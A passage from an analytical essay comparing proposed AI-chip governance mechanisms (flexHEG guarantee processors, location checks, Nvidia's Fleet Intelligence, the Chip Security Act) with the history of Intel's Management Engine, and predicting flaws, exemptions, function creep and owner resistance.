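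The number of known flaws in BMCs also depended heavily on scrutiny. Moore counts only one flaw in how BMCs implement IPMI's login procedure that was published between 2013 and the 2026 project. In that project, Moore's team examined the firmware with AI models and found several more.

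## Governance coprocessors proposed for AI chips, compared with the Management Engine

Proposals for governing AI chips range from a sealed coprocessor that could disable a chip to ordinary software that reports the chip's location. Only the software is widely used. The most ambitious proposal, flexHEG, exists as a design and an early prototype. It would put a processor on an AI chip in much the same position as the Management Engine in a PC, with privileged access and, in the stricter versions, outside the owner's control.

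### The flexHEG design

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) presents the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (FlexHEG) mainly as a way for rival states to make agreements about AI. Each state might accept a limit on the largest AI models if it could be sure that the other kept to it. But neither wants foreign inspectors studying its models, and they may not agree on a neutral inspector. ARIA, a British government research funding agency, commissioned the work.

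In this design, the device does the inspecting. Each AI chip, or small group of chips, is in a sealed enclosure with a *guarantee processor*, which sits between the chip and the outside world and can read everything that passes in or out. Suppose two states agree that nobody will train a model using more than a certain number of calculations. A check could work like this:

1. During training, each guarantee processor observes its own chip and counts the calculations.
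2. The guarantee processors exchange signed, encrypted messages and add up their counts.
3. They issue a signed certificate that the total was below the limit.
4. The other state checks the signature. It learns that the developer kept to the limit, but not the exact total or how the model works.

This is a form of attestation, which the Management Engine also performs. The guarantee processor could also enforce rules. For example, it might halt a training run if the model scored too high on a test of dangerous abilities, or block a large run unless the owner held an unexpired license.

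The certificate is only as reliable as the measurements behind it, and Petrie and Aarne's companion report on the hardware compares several sources for them. The instructions sent to the chip are informative only if the chip carries them out. Power use is hard to fake without altering the hardware, and an existing prototype measures it, but power readings give only a rough idea of what the chip is doing. Petrie and Aarne therefore favor an "interlock", in which all data entering or leaving the chip has to pass through the guarantee processor or a buffer that processor can read. The guarantee processor then does not have to rely on the chip's own reports.

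They would also like the guarantee processor to repeat a sample of the chip's work and compare the results. Nvidia's Blackwell chip has 192 main computing units, so rechecking the work of one would take about half a percent of the chip's computing power. This is far more than the 486-class core in the Management Engine can do.

The enclosure protects against people with physical access. There are two main versions:

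- A *tamper-evident* enclosure shows afterwards that somebody has opened it. This is enough if inspectors visit and nobody needs to stop misuse immediately.
- A *tamper-responsive* enclosure reacts while somebody is opening it. It erases the secret keys, and it can also destroy the AI chip by blowing a large number of tiny fuses.

Petrie and colleagues keep the tamper response separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely. Similar sealed devices already protect cryptographic keys, and nobody has publicly broken the models with the highest US government security rating, although researchers did break an older IBM device. An enclosure for AI chips would also have to let out much more heat than these devices do.

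FlexHEG differs most from Intel's Management Engine in how its firmware is updated. The guarantee processor would accept new firmware only if enough of the parties named in advance had approved it. Those parties could be the chip's owner alone or a group of states. Different kinds of update could need different approvals, and an update could change the approval rules for later ones. The guarantee processor would also block the chip if its owner failed to install updates regularly, perhaps every three months.

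Petrie and Aarne mention the Management Engine as a related processor, but call it "closed-source and obfuscated" and point to open alternatives. Their own design would be public, and auditors could scan randomly chosen chips to see whether they matched it. A chip could also have three guarantee processors from different manufacturers and follow the majority, so that a backdoor in one could not produce a false certificate. But Petrie and Aarne note that extra processors might give a saboteur more ways to stop the chip.

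The timetable looks optimistic. The flexHEG report, published in April 2025, called for the hardware to be ready for large-scale use by 2027. It also estimated that building the hardware into all leading chip designs would take one to four years, and that older chips would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to drop out of frontier AI development. Even if chip makers had started that month, both steps would have finished no earlier than the end of 2028. No chip maker seems to have announced that it is building flexHEG hardware. Hardware added to existing servers could arrive sooner, but an owner might find it easier to separate from the chip.

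### Licenses, location checks and signed records

Several cheaper options use hardware that AI chips already have. A chip maker could issue firmware that stops working unless the maker or a regulator regularly renews its license. The regulator could withhold renewal until auditors had seen evidence that the owner was following the rules. Two American research organizations, RAND and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), described versions of this idea in early 2024. RAND also considered limiting each chip's fast connections to a fixed group of other chips, so that smugglers could not assemble a supercomputer from chips sold separately.

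Licensing requires the chip maker's help, since only the maker can sign the firmware. It also depends on the signature check and rollback protection. Researchers have defeated both on some Intel and AMD chips. Petrie and Aarne regard existing firmware as harder to get around than software but not fully resistant to physical attacks.

A location check is more limited. A trusted server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a message, and the chip signs a reply with its own key. The round-trip time limits how far away the chip can be, because no signal travels faster than light, about 300 kilometers per millisecond. If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the signal had at most 5 milliseconds to travel each way, so the chip is within 1,500 kilometers. Such a reply to a landmark in Singapore could rule out mainland China.

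An owner can delay the reply, which makes the chip seem farther away, but can't make the signal travel faster than light. The check can therefore prove that a chip is near a landmark but not that it is far from one, and a chip in a permitted place may fail the check if its connection is slow. Like other attestation, the check can be defeated by copying the chip's key, because an ordinary computer near the landmark could then reply for a chip in another country.

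Petrie and colleagues describe using the location check either to report where a chip is or to restrict its use. In the stricter form, which policy documents often call *geofencing*, a chip stops working if it cannot prove it is near a trusted landmark.

The remaining option relies on confidential computing, a feature that isolates a program and its data from the rest of the server. The processor and GPU sign a record of the software that the server loads, and an auditor compares the record with the developer's logs. The startups Mithril Security and EQTY Lab were developing systems like this when Petrie and Aarne wrote. The record can show what a developer did with a chip, but it cannot stop the developer from running something else without a record. Petrie and Aarne think this approach may be good enough for regulation within one country, where a major effort to break the system would be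 difficult to hide.

### Processors that GPUs already contain

GPUs already have privileged control processors, which resemble the Management Engine more closely than most of the proposed coprocessors do. Petrie and Aarne cite reports that each Nvidia GPU has 10 to 40 small cores based on the open RISC-V design. Some of these cores make up the GPU System Processor, which communicates with the Nvidia driver on the server's main processor.

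According to a description that Petrie and Aarne quote, the GPU System Processor "has full access to everything in the GPU", including its memory controllers. During training, that memory holds the model and the data the GPU is working on. As with the Management Engine, this access is what the hardware permits, not necessarily what Nvidia's firmware uses. The security code on these small cores also appears to be formally verified, unlike the code on Intel's engine and on most of the processors in the previous section.

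With Nvidia's help, a firmware update could turn some of these cores into a governance coprocessor. The cores have direct access to the chip's state, and their signals are hard to tamper with because they are on the same piece of silicon. But outside auditors would find it harder to check firmware on a proprietary chip than on a separate, public design. Nvidia's control of the firmware seems to give it a position in AI data centers similar to Intel's in PCs, whether or not anyone builds a governance coprocessor.

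Two other parts of an AI server could do the job and are easier to replace. The network card handles the traffic between servers, up to 800 gigabits a second on one Nvidia model, and can read the GPU's memory directly. Amazon already uses its own cards in its version of Nvidia's 72-GPU system. The management module, a plug-in form of the BMC, can monitor the board's power use, but the main data does not pass through it, so an owner could more easily feed it false readings.

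Both would have to deal with an existing security feature. When confidential computing is on, Nvidia's GPUs stop other companies' devices from reading their memory. This protects a customer's model from a dishonest data center operator, but it would also block a guarantee processor added later, unless Nvidia made an exception.

### The Chip Security Act

US law does not yet require any of these mechanisms. The nearest thing to a requirement is the Chip Security Act, which Representative Bill Huizenga introduced in May 2025 to combat the smuggling of AI chips to China. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42–0 on March 26, 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act*.

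*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), a later proposed addition to the House's annual defense bill, would make the Commerce Department require a "chip security mechanism" for AI data center chips that companies export or move within a foreign country. The mechanism would have to make it possible to verify whether someone has illegally diverted a chip to a country under a US arms embargo or to another country that Commerce names.

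Despite its name, a chip security mechanism does not have to be on the chip. The text gives these examples:

- periodic inspections or inventories at the approved site;
- periodic attestations that all the chips are accounted for, from an American company that controls them or another organization that Commerce considers reliable;
- location checks using a landmark server and secure software or firmware;
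- any other method that Commerce finds convincing.

An attestation in this bill is a company's formal statement, not a signed message from a device. Commerce could therefore accept inspections and paperwork alone. It could also vary its requirements by region and company. An earlier text from the House China Select Committee defined the mechanism as software, firmware, hardware or physical security, without naming inspections or attestations.

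The bill would add little to the government's costs. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO, 2026) estimated that the Commerce Department would need the equivalent of ten more full-time employees, at a total cost of $12 million through 2031.

Huizenga's June text sets these deadlines, counting from the day the bill becomes law:

| Time | What Commerce must do |
|---|---|
| 210 days | Report to Congress on the mechanisms it plans to propose |
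| 270 days | Publish draft regulations |
| One year | Issue the final rule and require the mechanisms |
| Two years, then annually for three years | Report on possible stronger mechanisms |

Commerce could then require the stronger mechanisms within two years of finishing an assessment. Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that this could take about four years in total, and that the original bill gave 180 days for the basic requirement rather than a year. Rehman, who has no legal training, also objects that inspections need only be "periodic", because an owner who knows the date can move chips in advance. The concern is reasonable, but the wording doesn't prevent Commerce from requiring surprise visits.

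The June text is also weaker on enforcement than the committee's. In the March wording that Rehman quotes, the final rule *includes* a duty to report any signs of tampering and any chips whose location a mechanism fails to confirm, whereas in the June text the rule *may include* such a duty.

Supporters and opponents disagree about whether the bill allows kill switches. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, written to rebut criticism of the bill, overstates the restriction when it says the bill "explicitly forbids" them. The clause says that nothing in the section directs Commerce to require mechanisms that may hinder a chip's functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Commerce could not use the bill to justify demanding a kill switch, but the clause does not ban chip makers from building one, and another clause leaves Commerce's existing enforcement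 powers intact. The bill also does not direct Commerce to require location checks that need physical changes to the hardware.

The law would exempt chips in the United States and ordinary processors such as Intel's. The Commerce Department could also waive the requirements if it found that they unduly burdened American competitiveness. Even with location checks, the law would therefore be a tool for catching smugglers, not a general system for governing AI development.

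By mid-October 2026, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a defense bill (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). Leaders of both chambers then agreed to attach the Chip Security Act and two other bills on chip exports. On December 3, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott gave the last approval needed. The combined text could appear within days, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). As of December 4 it did not seem to be public, so the final wording on inspections, deadlines and kill switches could still differ from the June version.

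### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, at first argued that tracking might not work, calling the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, later said that Nvidia's technical staff had privately told him tracking was feasible, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster had nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to questions about his claim.

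Nvidia's own product is better evidence that basic tracking is feasible. On November 30, Nvidia announced that it would require non-US "neoclouds", newer companies that mainly rent out AI chips, to use its Fleet Intelligence software. Customers can use it to verify their chips' identity and location for Commerce Department audits. The software, introduced in 2025, already covered more than 100,000 data center GPUs.

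Nvidia designed its Fleet Intelligence service for more than export controls. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, describes a free, open-source service that shows customers where their GPUs are and whether they are working properly, and uses cryptography to check that nobody has tampered with them. The service estimates location from server data and communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

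At the time of the announcement, US officials were investigating how smugglers had obtained Nvidia's chips, the Commerce Department had just tightened its rules on access to chips in foreign data centers, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was about to testify before Congress. At the hearing, Huang acknowledged that people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China.

Some sellers have a commercial reason to accept tracking. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at an Illinois server company with customers in Malaysia, told Martin that his company would adopt the software if it helped customers get approval to buy GPUs. PC owners had no similar incentive to welcome the Management Engine, which came with the machine whether or not they wanted it.

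Nvidia, which publicly opposes kill switches, has not described any Fleet Intelligence function that would stop a GPU. A customer could presumably turn the software off and keep using the chips, but Nvidia or an auditor would see that the reports had stopped. A smuggler who has already resold the chips may not care. The software is most useful for monitoring companies that want to keep buying from Nvidia, which is probably why Nvidia can impose it through its sales terms.

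### A point-by-point comparison

Fleet Intelligence is software, not a coprocessor, but the table includes it because it is the only one of these governance systems in large-scale use.

| | Management Engine | FlexHEG | Fleet Intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it serves | Owners, IT departments, film companies | Whoever sets its rules, from the owner to a group of states | Chip owners, Nvidia and US export officials |
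| Whom it defends against | Mainly malware and thieves; for films, also the owner | The owner, who may be a state | Smugglers, including dishonest customers |
| What it can reach | Main memory and most of the PC | Everything entering or leaving the AI chip, and some of its internal state | Data on the GPU's health, identity and location |
| Network link | Its own, on machines with AMT | Needed to coordinate many chips | Needed for reporting |
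| Code | Secret | Public | Open source, but relies on Nvidia's proprietary chips |
| Who approves updates | Intel | Several parties, if the rules require it | Presumably Nvidia |
| Can the owner turn it off? | Mostly, with an unsupported setting | Not if it enforces rules for others | Probably, but others would notice |
| Number in use | Nearly every Intel PC since about 2008 | None beyond prototypes | More than 100,000 GPUs |

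Several of the attacks on the Management Engine described earlier required physical possession of the machine, and these matter more for a governance coprocessor. Intel could reasonably reply that most PC owners do not attack their own computers. A governance coprocessor, however, has to restrict the person who possesses it, and that person can open the machine in a laboratory, spend months on the attack, and buy more chips to practice on.

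FlexHEG does not need a remote login like AMT's, but this reduces its exposure to network attacks less than it seems. Its guarantee processor would still have to read messages from other devices, and an attacker could use those messages to exploit a programming error. If designers built the processor into the network card, all of the server's outside traffic would pass through it, which is more than passes through AMT.

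Publishing the code would answer the EFF's complaint that customers can't audit the engine. Publishing everything about the enclosure would be harder. Petrie and Aarne note that makers of sealed devices usually keep their defenses secret, because physical security favors the attacker more than cryptography does. A state that relied on the enclosure would want to know exactly how it works, but the same details could help a state that planned to open it.

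If updates required approval from several parties, no company or government could add a backdoor alone. Intel's signing system cannot guarantee this. However, each required party could also block a security fix. Flexible approval rules, such as letting a smaller group approve urgent fixes, could reduce this problem, but everyone would then have to trust that group more.

Some PCs never get new Management Engine firmware. Compulsory updates would largely solve this problem on AI chips, because a chip without the update would stop working. Petrie and colleagues took care that nobody could trigger the enclosure's destructive response remotely. But if the chip needs a new update every three months, the parties that approve updates can still shut it down remotely, though slowly, by withholding one.

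### Why an off switch is harder to offer

Intel could have offered every owner a supported version of the HAP bit without harming anyone else. An owner who halted the engine would lose only their own remote management, key storage and playback of protected films. Film companies would lose nothing, because they could withhold the keys to their films from any machine whose engine was halted.

An AI chip's owner can already run calculations, which the governance coprocessor is supposed to restrict. If the owner could halt the coprocessor and go on training models, its rules would apply only to people who chose to follow them. The chip therefore has to be unusable without the coprocessor. Intel similarly gave the Management Engine the start-up jobs that prevent owners from removing it. The interlock would make the chip depend on the coprocessor by controlling the chip's data. Another design that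 Petrie and Aarne consider would keep essential firmware encrypted with a key that is erased if somebody opens the enclosure. They warn that one leaked copy of the decrypted firmware might unlock every chip.

Verification leaves more room for compromise. If a state only has to prove what it has done with its chips, it can be allowed to turn off a guarantee processor, as long as the other side can see the resulting gap in the certificates and treat it as a possible violation. This requires a reliable record of how many chips exist and who has them, because nobody would notice missing certificates from a chip they didn't know about. The response also comes after the event, from inspectors or governments, while the chip keeps running.

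## What the Intel history predicts for AI chips

Intel's experience suggests six predictions about governance coprocessors on AI chips:

1. People will find severe flaws in them after the chips are in use.
2. Some of those flaws will need new silicon to fix.
3. Favored customers will get an exemption, and other people will discover it.
4. The coprocessor will take on jobs it did not have at first.
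5. Some owners will try to disable it.
6. Foreign buyers will suspect a backdoor, whether or not there is one.

The evidence for these predictions is uneven. For instance, several companies have shipped management processors with severe flaws, but the evidence for a hidden exemption comes only from Intel.

### Severe flaws will turn up after sale

Outsiders have found serious flaws in Intel's engine, AMD's PSP, Apple's security chips, Google's Titan M, and both open and closed BMC firmware. Confidential computing, which some proposals would use to produce signed records of AI training, has the same problem. In its annual security report, Intel writes that AMD reported 77% more flaws than Intel in this kind of firmware from 2023 to 2025. That percentage is only possible if Intel itself reported at least nine.

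This prediction is the most likely of the six to come true, because a single severe flaw would be enough. Chip makers may have learned from these failures. Nvidia's small control cores already seem to run formally verified security code, and manufacturers can now use AI to search firmware for flaws before they sell it. These methods should reduce the number of flaws, but a proof rules out only the kinds of error that someone specified.

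It is less clear whether people will find the flaws soon enough to matter, because AI chips become outdated quickly. The AMT login flaw went undiscovered for seven years after the first affected PCs went on sale. Petrie and Aarne cite an estimate by Epoch AI, a research institute, that an older generation of AI chips stops being useful for frontier development 2.7 to 3.9 years after the next generation launches. If a new generation launches every two years, each one has 4.7 to 5.9 years of frontier use after its own launch. A flaw hidden for seven years would then surface 1.1 to 2.3 years after that use ended.

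That would be reassuring if every generation had entirely new firmware. But the AMT error survived through six major versions and a change of processor. If a governance coprocessor's firmware carried an error forward in the same way, and somebody found it seven years after the first launch, several generations would have it:

| Generation launched in | Frontier use ends in | Position when somebody finds the flaw in year 7 |
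|---|---|---|
| Year 0 | Year 4.7 to 5.9 | Already behind the frontier |
| Year 2 | Year 6.7 to 7.9 | Possibly still in frontier use |
| Year 4 | Year 8.7 to 9.9 | In frontier use |
| Year 6 | Year 10.7 to 11.9 | In frontier use |

The age of the code therefore matters more than the age of the chip. Petrie and Aarne add that older chips would stay useful for longer if growth in AI computing slowed.

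Seven years is also a long time for a flaw to stay hidden. Positive Technologies reported the BUP flaw to Intel about two years after the first affected PCs appeared, and researchers broke Titan M within four years. The checkm8 error in Apple's chips, however, stayed hidden for about eight. A flaw found after two or four years would affect even the first generation of AI chips with governance coprocessors while they were still training frontier models.

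All these figures measure when someone reported a flaw, but a state trying to evade limits on AI would have good reason to keep an earlier discovery secret.

Chips too slow for frontier work can also matter. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, expects the cost of a given AI capability to fall about tenfold in a year. A dangerous model that needs the newest chips today may therefore need far fewer of them, or only older ones, in a few years.

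### How AI bug-finding changes the delay

For most of the engine's history, people looked for flaws with little help from AI. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model that could find previously unknown flaws on its own. Intel joined the group of companies that Anthropic invited to use it for defense. Manoharan (2026), Intel's head of security research, wrote in *Securing Hardware and Software for the AI Era with Project Glasswing* that Intel would use the model to scan drivers, system firmware and embedded firmware, and that attackers would inevitably get the same capabilities. Three months later, an Intel researcher wrote in *Software Robustness When AI Finds the Bugs* (2026) that the model was "collapsing the time between bug introduction and exposure."

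Moore's AI-assisted search of BMC firmware found previously unpublished login flaws, which supports Intel's view that the delay is shrinking. A shorter delay could help or harm governance, depending on who searches first.

Before a chip goes on sale, the manufacturer has a large advantage because it has the source code and can search for flaws for as long as it likes. A thorough search today would probably catch a mistake as simple as AMT's. Once the chip is on sale, anyone with a copy of the firmware can search it too.

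It also depends on whether an update can fix the flaw. If it can, and updates are compulsory, everyone except attackers is better off learning of the flaw in the first year than in the seventh. For a flaw in the silicon, early discovery could be much worse. If somebody published one a year after the chip's launch, the chip would, on the estimate above, spend another 3.7 to 4.9 years in frontier use with a publicly known flaw that nobody can repair.

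Manufacturers may also have trouble keeping up with the reports. HackerOne, a company that runs programs for reporting flaws, said that in open-source software the balance between findings and the capacity to fix them had "substantively shifted". Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research* reports that a program that rewarded people for finding such flaws paused payments. Chip makers have far more money than most open-source projects, but their fixes take longer to test and deliver.

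Intel also stopped paying for reports of flaws. Its rewards of up to $100,000 per flaw "appear suspended with no reason given", according to *Intel suspends bug bounty program that paid up to $100,000 per flaw* (Downing, 2026). Researchers can still report flaws through a new program, but it doesn't pay them. The old program opened to all researchers in 2018, and almost half of the flaws Intel fixed in 2020 came through it, according to *最高悬赏10万美元，英特尔突然关停漏洞赏金计划* (IT之家, 2026).

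Intel has apparently suspended its bug bounty program and has not said whether the suspension is permanent. A flood of AI-generated reports may have overwhelmed the company, but Westphal (2026), in *Intel hat Belohnungsprogramm für Fund von Sicherheitslücken offenbar eingefroren*, points out that this is speculation. Intel paid Ermolov and Goryachy a bounty for the BUP flaw in 2017. Someone who finds a similar flaw now has less reason to report it to Intel and more reason to look for another buyer.

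Intel's other response is to make flaws harder to exploit. A security company had used AI to develop an attack on the FreeBSD operating system, and Intel's researchers tested it. Programs store the addresses where the processor should continue after it finishes a task, and the attack took control by overwriting them. An Intel processor feature called Control-Flow Enforcement Technology keeps a protected second copy of each address and stops the program if the two differ. In Intel's test, the attack worked with the feature off and failed with it on.

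This is one test by a company that sells the feature, but the principle is sound. The attack on BUP also took control by overflowing a buffer and reusing pieces of Intel's own code, so a similar protection might have stopped it. The AMT login flaw did not corrupt memory, so this protection would not have stopped it.

AI will probably shorten the delay between a chip's release and the discovery of its flaws. It should also reduce the number of flaws in new chips, so the net effect on security is uncertain.

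### Some flaws will need new silicon

Intel, AMD and Apple have all sold chips whose start-up protections had flaws that no update could fix. Because three large companies made such mistakes separately, Intel's design is unlikely to be the only cause.

A governance coprocessor would also need some permanent code or circuitry to check the first piece of updatable firmware. Its designers could keep this part very small and prove important properties of it before production. That might well prevent an error like Intel's, where the boot ROM turned on memory protection too late. It would help less against attacks that disturb the chip's voltage.

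Replacing flawed chips with ones that have a corrected coprocessor would take years. Petrie and Aarne estimate that flexHEG chips would take 3.7 to 7.9 years in total to displace today's chips. A small correction to a boot ROM is easier than adding a new component, so the lower half of that range seems more likely for corrected chips.

Governments and chip makers could put the coprocessor on a part that technicians can replace, such as the network card. Technicians could then replace a coprocessor with flawed silicon sooner, and without discarding an expensive AI chip. However, owners could also separate the coprocessor from the AI chip more easily.

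The prediction is strong for a program that lasts several chip generations but only moderately strong for any one generation, since some boot ROMs never turn out to have a serious flaw.

### Exemptions for favored customers

Intel built the HAP bit for a US government program, and outsiders later found it. Dell sold machines with a disabled engine, but only to government customers. Both examples concern the same engine, so they are a single precedent and weak evidence for a general rule.

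The incentives favor the same outcome, though. A government that asks others to accept monitoring will probably not want inspectors near the chips its own military and intelligence agencies use. Some unequal treatment is already public. The Chip Security Act would exempt chips in the United States, and Nvidia's tracking requirement applies only to certain companies abroad. These exemptions are legal or commercial and did not require a hidden switch in the chip. But if every chip came with a coprocessor that enforced rules, the manufacturer would need a technical way to excuse the exempt ones.

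People who learn about an exemption cannot necessarily use it. Anyone able to write to the right part of a PC's flash chip could set the HAP bit, but a manufacturer could sign an exemption that works only on one particular AI chip. Smugglers would then want the exempt chips. A rival state that learned of the exemptions might also refuse limits that another country's army could escape.

Some customers will very likely get an exemption, and other people will probably find out about it. It is much less certain that ordinary owners will be able to use the exemption.

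### New jobs for the same processor

Intel first used the Management Engine for AMT and later also used it for copy protection, an anti-theft service, a built-in TPM and part of the BIOS check. Once every machine has a protected processor, adding a function to it costs less than adding another chip.

Nvidia's tracking software has already gained a new purpose. In December 2025, Nvidia advertised Fleet Intelligence, its software for managing data center chips, as "opt-in". To combat smuggling, the company made it compulsory for non-US neoclouds less than a year later, Martin reported. The software may not have changed much, but customers who once chose to use it to monitor their own equipment now have to use it to show that they are following export rules.

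Government policy can expand in the same way. According to Ball, the Biden administration began in October 2022 by restricting exports of a narrow range of chips to China, and by January 2025 it had proposed to regulate the spread of advanced chips and models worldwide. The Trump administration later abandoned that plan. Ball also describes examining a chip's calculations for malicious uses of AI as an obvious next job for a coprocessor that tracks the chip's location.

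FlexHEG is deliberately designed to take on new jobs. Petrie and Aarne want its guarantee processor to run general-purpose programs, so that a new rule needs only an update. This flexibility is useful because rules about AI go out of date quickly. Ball notes that some legal thresholds did not cover the first "reasoning" models, which were plainly at the frontier, because legislators wrote the thresholds before developers began training models that way. A processor that could check only one such threshold might become useless within a few years.

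Intel's history also has a counterexample, since the company removed the anti-theft module when it ended that service. Intel could also add functions without anyone else's permission, while flexHEG could require several parties to agree first. This requirement would restrain additions, but it would protect owners only if one of those parties shares their interests. For example, a group of governments could agree on a new use that every chip owner opposes.

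This prediction is nearly as strong as the one about severe flaws. It is harder to say how far the functions would expand, and that would depend more on politics than on engineering.

### Owners who want it off

Some PC owners spent weeks removing firmware from laptops that already worked, mainly because they did not trust the firmware. An AI company or government could gain far more by disabling a coprocessor that limited which models it could train or the countries where it could use its chips.

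Some buyers have already broken the rules. Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network* reported on restricted chips at a Chinese state company. Nvidia called smuggling "a drop in the bucket", but even if it is right about the scale, a buyer who acquires chips illegally would have a strong motive to disable anything that reported the chips' location.

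Unlike PC owners, most owners of AI chips would risk a lot by tampering with them. A large cloud company, for example, depends on Nvidia for repairs, software and its next order of chips. The number of owners who try may therefore be small. But a single government that found a reliable method could use it on thousands of chips, whereas a PC owner who disabled the Management Engine affected only their own computer.

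A tamper-evident enclosure may deter owners who want to cheat in secret, because an inspection could reveal the tampering. A government that had already decided to abandon an agreement openly would not care about being caught, so only a tamper-responsive enclosure could stop it.

Owners could also avoid the coprocessor by using other hardware. Ball thinks strict controls on AI chips could encourage an underground market, since people can already run sophisticated models on high-end consumer machines and train more modest ones on computers in different places. Such avoidance is a bigger problem for rules about how people use existing models than for limits on frontier training, which still requires very large numbers of the best chips.

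Honest owners might join the opposition if the coprocessor got in their way. A false alarm could interrupt a long and expensive training run, or destroy the chip if the enclosure is designed to do that when it detects tampering. Petrie and Aarne want such errors to be rare and the added cost to be small. They roughly guess that a cost increase of more than 1–2% would normally be a significant burden, with that threshold rising to 5% if regulations require the hardware and 20% if it has high-level support.

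Some owners will almost certainly try to disable a coprocessor that restricts them. The Management Engine is poor evidence of how many would succeed, because Intel did not put it in a sealed enclosure designed to resist tampering by its owner.

### Foreign buyers and the H20 chip

In 2025, the Chinese government questioned Nvidia about possible backdoors in the H20, an AI chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market to comply with American export limits. At the time, the US had only proposed location checks.

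In mid-July of that year, the Trump administration let Nvidia resume H20 sales to China. On July 31, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned the company over fears that somebody could track the chips and turn them off remotely, according to CTV News' *China summons Nvidia over backdoor safety risks in H20 chips*. The regulator told Nvidia to explain the risks and submit supporting documents.

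Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) translates the Chinese regulator's statement, which gives two reasons for concern: American lawmakers had called for tracking functions in exported chips, and unnamed American AI experts had supposedly revealed that Nvidia's tracking and remote-shutdown technologies were already mature. The statement mentions "serious security issues" but does not describe any backdoor found in an H20.

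The worry about tracking had some basis. The Chip Security Act was already before Congress, and the White House's AI Action Plan, published the week before, recommended exploring location checks on advanced chips. Nvidia replied the same evening that its chips had no backdoors and no way for anyone to access or control them remotely.

China also had reasons to raise the issue that had little to do with the H20's design. On July 21 its Ministry of State Security had warned that foreign chips might contain backdoors and suggested using Chinese chips for sensitive work. The government was in trade talks with the US and wanted Chinese companies to rely less on American technology. The summons was not a penalty, and Geopolitechs estimated the likely maximum fine at 500,000 yuan, which is trivial for Nvidia. But the summons could have led to a formal security review like the one that made Micron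 lose many of its Chinese customers.

The Micron case also shows that China can exclude an American product that has no governance coprocessor. Micron mainly makes memory chips, which contain nothing like the Management Engine. A coprocessor that could actually track or disable chips would make the accusation easier to believe, but leaving the coprocessor out might not prevent it.

### Nvidia's case against kill switches

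Reber sets out Nvidia's position in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, a post on the company's website. Reber writes that Nvidia's chips do not have backdoors or kill switches and should not have them. A permanent control built into a chip, Reber argues, creates a single point of failure that hackers or hostile governments could exploit by taking over the control, and customers would stop trusting American technology even if nobody took it over.

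Reber's main historical example is the Clipper Chip, which the US government introduced in 1993. The chip encrypted communications, but the government kept a way to obtain the keys so that its agencies could listen in. Researchers found flaws in the design, and people distrusted the chip because of the government's access.

The example supports Reber's point about trust better than the one about hackers. The best-known flaw, which the cryptographer Matt Blaze published in 1994, let users keep the encryption but block the government's access, and it did not help strangers read anyone's messages. It is a closer precedent for owners escaping a governance coprocessor than for criminals taking one over.

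Reber accepts optional software that customers knowingly control, but compares a hardware kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake. The distinction is reasonable, though Nvidia has since made it less clear. Fleet Intelligence is software that customers know about, but non-US neoclouds must now accept it to buy from Nvidia.

Nvidia also has a large commercial interest in this argument. It wants to sell chips in China and elsewhere, and a tracking requirement could drive customers away. Reber may still be right, but Nvidia's interest is a reason to check the argument against cases in which the company has no stake.

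Ball gives one such example. US law requires telephone companies to build in access for police wiretaps, and hackers linked to China used that access, at least in part, to get into American telecommunications systems. Ball argues that a coprocessor that inspected AI calculations would be at least "a government-mandated security vulnerability" and at worst a means of government surveillance. The chips could monitor how people use models that anyone can download, which the models' developers can't do, but Ball thinks this advantage does not justify the loss of privacy and security.

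The wiretap case is strong evidence against a coprocessor that can copy an AI company's data and send it elsewhere, but much weaker evidence against a location check, which only has to sign a short reply. An intruder who took over a location check might make a chip appear to be somewhere else, but could not necessarily read the model being trained on that chip.

Ball also warns that further chip controls would give rival countries another reason to develop their own chips, which would eventually make American controls useless abroad. China already had such reasons, so it is hard to tell how much a coprocessor would add to them.

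The evidence that foreign buyers will suspect a backdoor is very strong for China, which has treated Micron, Intel and Nvidia as possible security risks. It is moderately strong for friendlier countries. Some Europeans worry about the Management Engine, but the head of France's cybersecurity agency does not expect cloud providers to avoid foreign chips.

### Why AI chips might do better

Supporters of governance coprocessors can point out that AI chips differ from PCs. Professionals run large data centers, and there are far fewer of these than offices and homes with computers. A regulator could find the operators, and a manufacturer could require them to install updates, as flexHEG would.

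This is a good answer to the problem of PCs that never get new firmware, but it does not address the flaws themselves. Professionals also run the servers whose BMCs attackers have exploited, so the advantage depends on making updates compulsory. Compulsory updates give whoever approves them a slow way to shut the chips down.

A governance coprocessor could be much simpler than the Management Engine. It would not need a remote desktop, a web server or copy protection for films. If it had no network login, it could not have the kind of flaw that AMT had. Designers could also publish its code and circuit design, as Petrie and Aarne propose.

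These choices would probably help, but designers can't get all their benefits at once. A coprocessor without a network link could store signed records for an inspector to collect, but it could not answer a location check or coordinate with thousands of other chips. A coprocessor could instead send its messages through the server rather than over its own connection, but the server's owner could then block or delay them. Buyers would still need to check that sample chips match the published design.

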